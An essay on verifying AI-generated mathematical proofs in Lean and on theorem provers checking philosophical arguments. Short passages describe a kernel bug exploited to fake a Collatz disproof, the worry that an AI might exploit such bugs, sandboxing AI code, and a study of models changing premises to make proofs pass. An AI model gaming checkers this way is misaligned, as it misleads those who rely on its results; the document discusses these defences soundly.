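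Someone who knows Lean would notice the zero quickly, but other statements take much longer to read. A recent Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, in which the definitions that matter fill about 5,600 lines. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases that fit none of the classification's infinite families. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a group were missing from the list, the theorem would be false, so the proof is decent evidence that none is missing. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would make the theorem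 easier to prove.

The first question also matters for a large set of results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), there were 722 papers, and OpenAI reported that its models had spent an average of three hours on each result. Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, though he also counts 290 theorems with code, which would be closer to 40%. For around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper.

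A sign error has already led to the retraction of three of the 722 papers, none of which had Lean code. A kernel detects this sort of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. The three retractions shouldn't be treated as an error rate, because nobody had worked through all the other papers.

Buzzard found that answering the second question can take powerful hardware, even though it sounds trivial. Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own computer soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files.

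The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. An author might redefine an important term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or include contradictory assumptions above the theorem, from which anything follows. A program called Comparator guards against such tricks. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file, and the program checks that the submitted theorem is the same statement, that it uses no forbidden axioms and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists what the guarantee assumes, including that the kernel is correct and that the code cannot escape its sandbox.

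When Buzzard wrote his post, nobody had yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's results. He had no reason to expect failures.

### A bug in the kernel

The fourth question became pressing in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that an AI had helped to produce and that contained no "sorry". The conjecture, which mathematicians suspect is true, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof gave no evidence against this, because it worked only by exploiting a missing check in the kernel.

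de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan boiled the file down to a short proof of a contradiction, and that the developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report. Until then, someone who knew about the bug could have used it to prove any statement at all. It was a mistake in the program and not in the logic behind it. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted the file too. But that was because of a different bug, which nanoda no longer had by the time the official one came to light. So checking with a second kernel would have worked for anybody who had kept the second kernel up to date.

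An AI model under pressure to produce a proof might find such a bug and use it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. But models had become very good at finding bugs, and he thought the real solution was a kernel that came with a proof of its correctness. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under his supervision. The proof shows that con-leche will never accept a contradiction, provided the set theory that the proof assumes is consistent.

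The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) argues that the same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions. The arrangement is slightly circular, since the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This would do harm only if a bug in the official kernel had let through a mistake in that proof, and the mistake hid a real fault in con-leche.

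### The Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels got their most important use a few weeks later. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conjecture, if true, would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

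On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a wider family of functions. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, and there was no paper. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had guided the model over months of work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

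Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the code the same day. He recorded in his log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored definition of the zeta function. The proof checker Nanoda finished checking the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

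A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers Buzzard's four questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
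| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and both found a match. |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. |

They ran the last of these checks on an export of the proof, which is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. The resulting theorem is about as certain as anything of its length could be.

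The certified statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to supply one. Details like this matter to a reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have chosen the original wording to suit the proof's code. The certification covers only this statement, although Sutherland's log records checks on all five of Alpöge's main theorems, which include the generalised versions.

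On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. One expert had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it Vakil added that several people had contacted him about problems that AI models had helped them find. Masullo's proof, written in ordinary prose, was still uncertain after months with a specialist reader, whereas the AI's proof was certified within a day despite being hundreds of times longer.

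### When the Lean proof is not the written proof

Most formal proofs by AI are translations of written proofs, produced by autoformalisation. Tanswell and Berg warned that such a translation might change the argument, and *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports cases in which it did.

In the simplest case, the theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and both of its factors are non-negative when x is at least −1. The chatbot produced a proof that used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check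 on the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was valid.

The model translates a written proof into the language of Lean, a proof assistant, and revises the translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the result proves the theorem. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation cannot pass, so the model has to find another proof.

Their main case is much harder. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of viscous fluids. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and released a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. The paper and the code also give different bounds on a term involving pressure, with different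 arguments for them.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The difference, an extra derivative, is small and does not undermine the final result. But a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma in other work would be relying on a version that Lean never checked.

It has been proved that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into a proof assistant's formal language. Suppose an author defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether this is so. Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation will compile even if the number does not exist.

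The theorem is correct but probably has limited practical importance. It is about the hardest cases in an infinite family, which people cannot always decide either. A careful author also shows that a number exists before using it.

Bastounis and colleagues also give more worrying evidence from practice. In spring 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, a project Hales lists among the year's milestones. But Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined some of the translations. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another found that in algebraic geometry the successes were exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. These comments concern particular books and are not an audit of all 26. Still, Meta had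 checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with other AI models, and those checks evidently missed many errors.

Alpöge's release avoids this particular problem, because there is no written proof for the code to disagree with.

### Certified but not understood

On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested" (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The first, a proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, has a paper that people can read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, has a clear general strategy, but its paper needs rewriting. The Riemann hypothesis came last. All three have Lean proofs, so Tao's order has little to do with how certain they are.

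Tao is ranking how well people understand the proofs. Someone who understands a proof can say which ideas made it work and might be able to use them on a different problem. For some problems, this understanding matters more than the answer. In a post from early September, before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters already work well without knowing whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Much of the problem's value lay in the new mathematics that people hoped to develop while trying to solve it. Tao feared that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

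Many mathematicians share the concern. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter in September 2026 that described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that for most of history, anyone who proved a hard theorem had almost certainly understood something new, so universities could reward understanding by rewarding proofs. That no longer works if a machine can produce the proof alone, so Sanderson suggests giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which help people see why a result holds. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether AI might leave mathematics "solved", as many people think it has left chess and Go.

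Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and on that view a Lean certificate achieves a great deal. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone ever understands Alpöge's code.

In Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and denies that he knows OpenAI's results to be true until he has studied them himself. This seems too strict, because by the same standard mathematicians would know hardly any theorems outside their own specialisms. An appeal to authority also usually requires trust in a person, whereas anybody with a big enough computer can recheck the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. Friedman is right, though, that someone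 who accepts the result in this way has not followed the reasons for it.

Such proofs are hard to follow only partly because the code is long. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary prose. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted it once each. For each proposition, the models received the statement and a list of the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions they could cite, but not Euclid's proof. An AI judge marked the results, and two human experts reviewed every proof the judge had marked wrong. Opus made 26 mistakes in 1,395 proofs, but it proved every proposition correctly at least once. The judge found no mistakes by the two newer models.

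To compare two proofs, Li and colleagues divided the number of sources that both proofs cite by the number that at least one of them cites. The result averaged about 0.68 for two runs of Opus and 0.37 for Opus and Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Heath's proof and the AI proof of Proposition 18 of Book V have no citations in common. In modern notation, the proposition is that if a/b = c/d, then (a + b)/b = (c + d)/d. Heath's text derives this from three earlier propositions, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion. Li and colleagues call the AI's style "building from the ground up". Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established results made almost no difference.

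Some of the gap may come from differences in citation practice. Euclid often relies on a definition without citing it, while the models were told to list everything they used. The study classified 68% of the Opus proofs as taking the same route as Euclid's but citing things at a different level of detail. However, the models also tended to reach further back when Li and colleagues counted only citations of earlier propositions, and citation practice does not explain that so easily. A bigger weakness is that the study compared the models with only one human author, so it is hard to say whether the 0.37 reflects a difference between machines and people or just between Heath's Euclid and everyone else.

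The study also did not test whether readers find these proofs harder, though they plausibly would. When a proof rebuilds a familiar theorem from definitions instead of citing it, readers can't see at once which earlier result the proof relies on, even if every line is correct.

### Whether the statement is the right one

People might one day leave the explaining to machines as well, but it is harder to see how they could hand over Buzzard's first question. The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is what mathematicians meant. A model can compare the informal and formal statements and give an opinion, which may help find mistakes. But the kernel does not check that opinion, and Meta's textbooks show how badly wrong such opinions can be. Translating the formal statement back into English does not help much, because somebody then has to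 decide whether the translation is faithful.

People can make the judgement easier by keeping the statement short and building it from definitions already tested in other work. For example, Loeffler and Stoll's project used Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about prime numbers. A serious mistake in those definitions would probably have shown up there. Mathematicians also have the advantage of rarely disagreeing about what a conjecture means, and in 2026 number theorists were not arguing about the content of the Riemann hypothesis.

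People sometimes have to choose between several precise versions of a question. For example, OpenAI's theorem of September 2026 allows an outside force to act on the fluid, while the Navier–Stokes result in Tao's list does not. Lean can certify both, but people have to decide for themselves whether the first already answered the question about fluids that had interested them.

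## Philosophical arguments checked by theorem provers

Proof assistants can check arguments outside mathematics, including arguments about God or morality, if someone can write the premises in the software's language. Leibniz hoped for something like this in the seventeenth century. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025), Benzmüller and Scott quote his prediction that a universal symbolic language would let people reason about metaphysics and morals "in much the same way as in geometry and analysis". He imagined that philosophers who disagreed would write out their reasoning in this language, say "Calculemus" ("let us calculate"), and calculate who was right.

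### Gödel's ontological argument

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles, without any observation of the world. Anselm of Canterbury gave a famous one almost a thousand years ago. The logician Kurt Gödel worked on his own version for decades and showed a sketch of it to Dana Scott at Princeton in spring 1970. Scott mentioned it in a seminar, and word spread quickly. Scott's slightly altered version is easier to start with.

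The argument uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Logicians usually explain it with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A statement is necessary in a world if it is true in every world accessible from there, and possible if it is true in at least one of them. Different modal logics put different conditions on accessibility:

- K has no conditions.
- KB makes accessibility symmetric, so if one world can reach another, the second can reach the first.
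- S4 lets every world reach itself, and also reach whatever it can reach in several steps.
- S5 combines the conditions of KB and S4. Philosophers have usually discussed Gödel's argument in S5.

The only undefined term is "positive". Roughly, a positive property is one that a perfect being should have. Scott's version has three definitions:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
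- An essence of a being is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its properties.
- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, every accessible world contains something with that essence.

It also has five axioms:

1. For every property, either the property or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
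3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The proof begins by showing that a God-like being is possible. If nothing could have a certain positive property, that property would necessarily imply every other property, including its own negation, because nothing could have it while lacking another. Its negation would then also be positive by axiom 2, which contradicts axiom 1. Every positive property is therefore possible, including being God-like, which is positive by axiom 3.

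Next, being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. All of the being's properties are positive, because if one were not, its negation would be positive and the being would have both the property and its negation. By axiom 4, these properties are also positive in every accessible world, so anything God-like in those worlds has them too.

If a possible world contains a God-like being, that being has necessary existence by axiom 5, so every world accessible from that world contains a God-like being. If accessibility is symmetric, our world is one of those worlds. The same reasoning, starting from our world, then shows that a God-like being exists necessarily.

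### What the provers found

The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the logician Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo ran this argument through several theorem provers, programs that search for proofs automatically. They first had to translate the modal logic because the provers could not handle it directly. In their translation, a statement is a function that gives "true" or "false" for each world, and "necessarily p" means that p is true in every accessible world. They also used Nitpick, a program that looks for small models, which are imagined situations in which a set of statements is true. A model of the axioms shows that they are consistent. A model in which the axioms are true and the conclusion is false, called a countermodel, shows that the argument is invalid.

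*Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) reports that Scott's axioms are consistent and that his argument is valid. The simplest model of the axioms has one world with one God-like being. The provers found most of the steps within seconds, but could not derive the conclusion from the axioms without being given the intermediate theorems.

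Gödel's own version is inconsistent. His definition of essence doesn't require a being to have its own essences. A property that nothing can have, such as not being identical to oneself, necessarily implies every property, for the reason given above, so on his definition it is an essence of everything. Necessary existence is positive, so something in some accessible world has it. Every world accessible from that one must then contain something that is not identical to itself. At least one world is accessible from it, because the axioms hold everywhere and so necessary existence is possible there too, which produces a contradiction.

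The prover LEO-II found the inconsistency in 2013, about four decades after Gödel's manuscript began to circulate. The philosopher Robert Adams had already pointed out that an impossible property would count as an essence of everything, and that this had undesirable consequences, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Scott had added the missing clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it repaired anything. Some of Gödel's earlier notes include the clause, so he may have forgotten it. LEO-II's output was hard to read, and Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016) that it took them a long time to understand and verify.

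The results depend on the modal logic as follows.

| Result | Modal logic |
|---|---|
| Gödel's own axioms are inconsistent | Already in K |
| Scott's axioms are consistent | Even in S5 |
| A God-like being is possible (Scott) | Already in K |
| A God-like being exists necessarily (Scott) | KB is enough; K and S4 are not |
| Whatever is true is necessarily true (Scott) | KB is enough; K is not |

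Some philosophers had criticised Gödel for relying on a logic as strong as S5. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo call this criticism "provably pointless", since the weaker logic KB is enough. They are right about objections to S5 as a whole, but a critic can still object to symmetry, which KB also assumes and which the proof needs to get from a possible God to an actual one.

The result in the last row of the table is called modal collapse, and the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed it before anyone checked the argument by computer. Suppose it is raining in Paris. Then the God-like being has the property of being such that it is raining in Paris, which is odd, but the logic allows it. Being God-like necessarily implies all of the being's properties, and every accessible world contains a God-like being, so it is raining in Paris in all of them. The same goes for every other truth, so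 nothing could have been otherwise. Many philosophers take this as a reason to change the axioms, though Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably welcomed it.

C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each proposed a change, and computer checks have confirmed that both versions are valid and avoid the collapse. Anderson drops half of axiom 1, so that neither a property nor its negation has to be positive, and adjusts the definitions to match. Fitting applies "positive" to the set of things that have a property, instead of to the property as a concept. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes the drawbacks of both changes. Anderson's axioms allow several God-like beings that differ in their neutral properties. On Fitting's reading, if honesty is positive, then no honest person could have been dishonest.

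### Anselm's argument and a theory of abstract objects

Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta applied a prover to Anselm's older argument, which defines God as the conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable. Their reconstruction of 1991 had three premises:

1. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
2. There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.
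3. If that thing does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the ontological argument to a theorem prover called Prover9. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that Prover9 derived God's existence from premise 3 alone. But Prover9 could not express phrases of the form "the thing such that…", and the substitute Oppenheimer and Zalta used for them had made the proof too easy. They acknowledge this in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), and say that the philosopher Paweł Garbacz had noticed some of the problems in 2012. With a better translation, Prover9 needs all three premises.

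The faulty proof still led them to a different argument that works with premise 3 alone. Suppose that God does not exist. By premise 3, something conceivable is then greater than the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable. In their logic, a simple statement about "the such-and-such" is true only if there is a such-and-such. So there is a thing than which nothing greater is conceivable, which contradicts the claim that something conceivable is greater than it.

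The shorter argument is valid but seems unlikely to persuade anyone. Premise 3 has the form "if God does not exist, then…", so it is automatically true if God exists. The argument shows that if premise 3 is true, God exists. Premise 3 is therefore equivalent to the conclusion in this logic, and anyone who doubts that God exists has the same reason to doubt premise 3. A prover that finds a proof with fewer premises may only have found the premise that already contains the conclusion.

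Daniel Kirchner made a discovery that was more useful to the philosopher whose work he was checking, Zalta. Zalta's theory of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters, distinguishes two ways of having a property. Sherlock Holmes *encodes* being a detective, because that is part of what defines him, but he does not *exemplify* it as a living detective does. The theory says that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

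This threatens a paradox. Let R be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and take an abstract object that encodes only R. If the object exemplifies R, it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be R, so the object does not exemplify R. But if it does not exemplify R, it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies R.

Zalta knew about this paradox and had a rule against defining properties in terms of encoding. While representing the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle, Kirchner found a loophole. The rule did not cover formulas inside phrases of the form "the x such that…", so one could still put the forbidden definition there. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, call this a "crucial but overlooked fact". The theory now lets some expressions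 for properties, including the paradoxical ones, refer to nothing, just as "the present king of France" refers to no one. The work also produced a new theorem. Zalta had shown that his theory implies that there are at least six different properties. Every model that Kirchner's team built had at least sixteen, and the team then proved within the theory that there must be at least that many.

Theorem provers have been most valuable to philosophy for finding contradictions that experts had missed, as LEO-II and Kirchner both did. Philosophers who disagree about God or abstract objects can still agree that a contradiction needs fixing.

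### Theorems about value

Ethics and the theory of choice also contain theorems in the ordinary mathematical sense. Each proves that certain claims are either all true or all false.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed four things about a person's preferences:

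- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is the same.

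They proved that someone meets these conditions exactly when there is a number u(x) for each outcome x such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility,

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. Continuity provides the numbers. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a 70% chance of the best outcome with a 30% chance of the worst, then B has a utility of 0.7. So anyone who denies that rational people maximise expected utility in this sense must also deny that rationality requires all four conditions.

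John Harsanyi applied this to society in 1955. Suppose that every person's preferences meet the four conditions, and that so do those of an impartial planner who ranks lotteries for society as a whole. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is indifferent, and prefers one lottery to another whenever everyone does. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

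W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

This is close to utilitarianism, though giving everyone equal weight requires further assumptions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying independence to the planner. If the planner has one indivisible good and is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was fairer. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, but it shows that anyone who accepts the other assumptions and rejects the weighted sum must reject independence, even though independence looks harmless.

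Population ethics asks how to compare populations of different sizes, and its best-known theorems are impossibility results. A simple one says that these four claims cannot all be true:

1. A population becomes better if everyone in it becomes better off and extra people with lives worth living join it.
2. If two populations are the same size, and one has a higher total of welfare and shares it equally while the other does not, then the equal one is better.
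3. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. No population whose members all have lives barely worth living, however large, is better than a population of a million very happy people.

For the proof, let A be a million people with a welfare of 100 each. Let B contain the same million people at 101, and another 99 million at 1. By claim 1, B is better than A. Let Z be 100 million people at 3 each, which gives a total welfare of 300 million, compared with 200 million in B. By claim 2, Z is better than B, so by claim 3 it is better than A. But lives at 3 are barely worth living, so by claim 4, Z is not better than A. If 3 seems too high, a larger number of extra people with lower welfare gives the same result.

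The philosopher Derek Parfit called the denial of claim 4 the repugnant conclusion. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) encodes a version of his puzzle in Isabelle. Some philosophers resolve the puzzle by giving up claim 3, which many others find too radical. The Isabelle encoding suggests a less radical solution, which depends on distinguishing "better than" as a relation between possible worlds from "better than" as a relation between statements. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved similar theorems from conditions that are harder to reject. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the verdict that his result challenges "the very existence of a satisfactory population ethics".

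Formal checking is worth doing even for famous results, as a related theorem shows. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options meets a short list of plausible conditions. According to *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), Tobias Nipkow formalised proofs of this theorem in Isabelle and found that the central lemma of one published proof left out material in two places. He could not formalise that proof as written, though the theorem itself was never in doubt.

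### Should AI write moral philosophy as theorems?

One promising proposal is that AI should do moral philosophy by writing proofs like these. Developers can't easily train a model to be good at philosophy if they can't tell good answers from bad ones, but software can check a formal proof. The mathematics is also usually easy compared with what models now prove. The hard part is finding a set of conditions that look harmless but conflict, and a model can try far more combinations than a person can.

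A correct theorem can still be worthless. One of its conditions might assume the conclusion, as premise 3 of Anselm's argument does, or the theorem might restate an old one in different words. For example, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for social choice can both respect unanimous preferences and guarantee each person a small sphere of individual liberty. A proof that no well-designed AI system can do both would add little to Sen's. Theorem provers can show that a proof never uses one of its conditions, as they did for parts of Gödel's argument. But they cannot determine whether the remaining conditions are plausible enough for their conflict to be surprising, which is most of what makes an impossibility theorem interesting.

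The proposal seems right, but it covers only a small part of the subject. Parfit's puzzle is important because people find all four claims hard to give up. A model could derive a contradiction from four claims that nobody believes, and a proof assistant would accept that proof too.

### Language models as translators

Most philosophy is not written as theorems, so someone has to translate it into formal logic before a proof assistant can check it. That was slow work for specialists, but language models now do some of it. Benzmüller used Claude to help prepare an Isabelle formalisation in 2026, and then reviewed and verified every formal claim himself.

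Other researchers have automated more of the process. In *ReviewScore* (2025), a model reconstructs arguments from peer reviews of scientific papers as premises and a conclusion, then translates them into formal logic. A solver, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together, checks whether each argument is valid. If an argument is invalid, the model tries again. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar method to arguments from debates and removes premises that the conclusion does not need.

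*ReviewScore* reconstructs every argument as valid, often by adding a premise of the form "if this, then that". The solver can therefore confirm that the reconstruction is valid even if the original author reasoned badly or never accepted the added premise.

Error rates are available for simpler material. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two models on 303 logical reasoning problems in Lean, looking for cases in which a model changed the premises to make a proof easier. When a model did the whole task at once, it did not do this systematically, and its definite answers were right 94–98% of the time. Splitting the task into a translation step and a proof step changed where unfaithful translations occurred but did not eliminate them, and the available detection methods missed some kinds altogether.

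Longer texts were much harder. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) tested models on formalising a whole logic textbook. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 tied for the best pass rate, 20.3%, and performance fell to nearly zero on two of the more abstract chapters. Logic textbooks are among the most precise kinds of prose, so these results might seem a bad sign for philosophy.

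But newer models translate much better. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often mathematical statements translated into Lean compile but don't mean what they should. For one system, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that two AI judges also accepted as faithful. Human reviewers of the rejected translations confirmed that 23.8 of those points were real errors. As the judge, GPT-5.2 accepted 21% of its own one-shot translations and 83% of those by each of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 of the later models' translations, but a further review found real errors in only four, and most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes.

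None of these studies measures how often models mistranslate philosophical prose, and the error rates they report probably don't apply to it. Mathematical terms like "prime" and "continuous" have agreed definitions, which are usually in Lean's library already. The library has no entry for "knows", "harms" or "could have done otherwise", and philosophers often disagree about what these words mean. A reviewer can therefore count the errors in a translation of a mathematical statement, but two different translations of a philosophical sentence might both be defensible.

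### One passage, several translations

This happens even when the passage is already half formal. Instead of Scott's axiom 3, Gödel's manuscript has an axiom that the combination of two positive properties is positive, with a footnote extending this to any number of properties. When Benzmüller and Scott left out the footnote, the provers could not show that a God-like being is possible and Nitpick found no countermodel, which looked like a failure of the software.

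Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, explains why both searches failed. Without the footnote there is a countermodel, but it is infinite, and Nitpick searches only for finite ones. Its individuals are the natural numbers. A free ultrafilter sorts sets of numbers into "large" and "small", so that exactly one of any set and its complement is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and every finite set is small. A property counts as positive if the set of numbers that have it is large. Being different from 7 is therefore positive, because only 7 lacks this property, and the same holds for every other number. But no number is different from itself, so no number has all the positive properties. In Gödel's version, the possibility of God therefore depends on including the footnote with the axioms.

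The rest of Benzmüller's paper is about a disagreement over one phrase. Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that no version of the argument can escape modal collapse if its positive properties form an ultrafilter that God generates. This means roughly that for every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, that the positive properties follow the rules given above for large sets, and that they are exactly the properties God has.

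Benzmüller's counterexample has two worlds and one being. In each world, the positive properties are the ones the being has there. The being is therefore God-like in both worlds, and the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each. It rains in only one of the worlds. In that world, it is true but not necessarily true that it is raining, so there is no modal collapse. Axiom 4 fails in this model because the property of being such that it is raining is positive in one world and not in the other. Benzmüller also proves that if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in every world, axiom 4 and modal collapse are equivalent.

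So the claim by Odifreddi and Gomes is false if each world can have its own ultrafilter. But if "the ultrafilter" means the same one in every world, the phrase already implies axiom 4 and, as Benzmüller concedes, they are right about Gödel's version. He calls this a natural reading of their paper. Isabelle has checked the proofs on his side, but neither it nor Lean can check what an author meant.

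### If these premises, then this

Even when everyone agrees on the translation, the software certifies only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. In Isabelle's proof of Gödel's theorem, "positive" is just the letter P with some axioms attached. Benzmüller and Scott show that if someone reads P as "negative" instead, the same axioms prove that there necessarily exists a being with every negative property. Formally, this being is identical to Gödel's God.

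The same is true in ethics. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) includes a proof in Isabelle that Kant's theory prohibits lying. The proof assumes a definition of lying and a convention that people trust what others tell them. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a critic of Kant would question them before questioning the steps that Isabelle checked.

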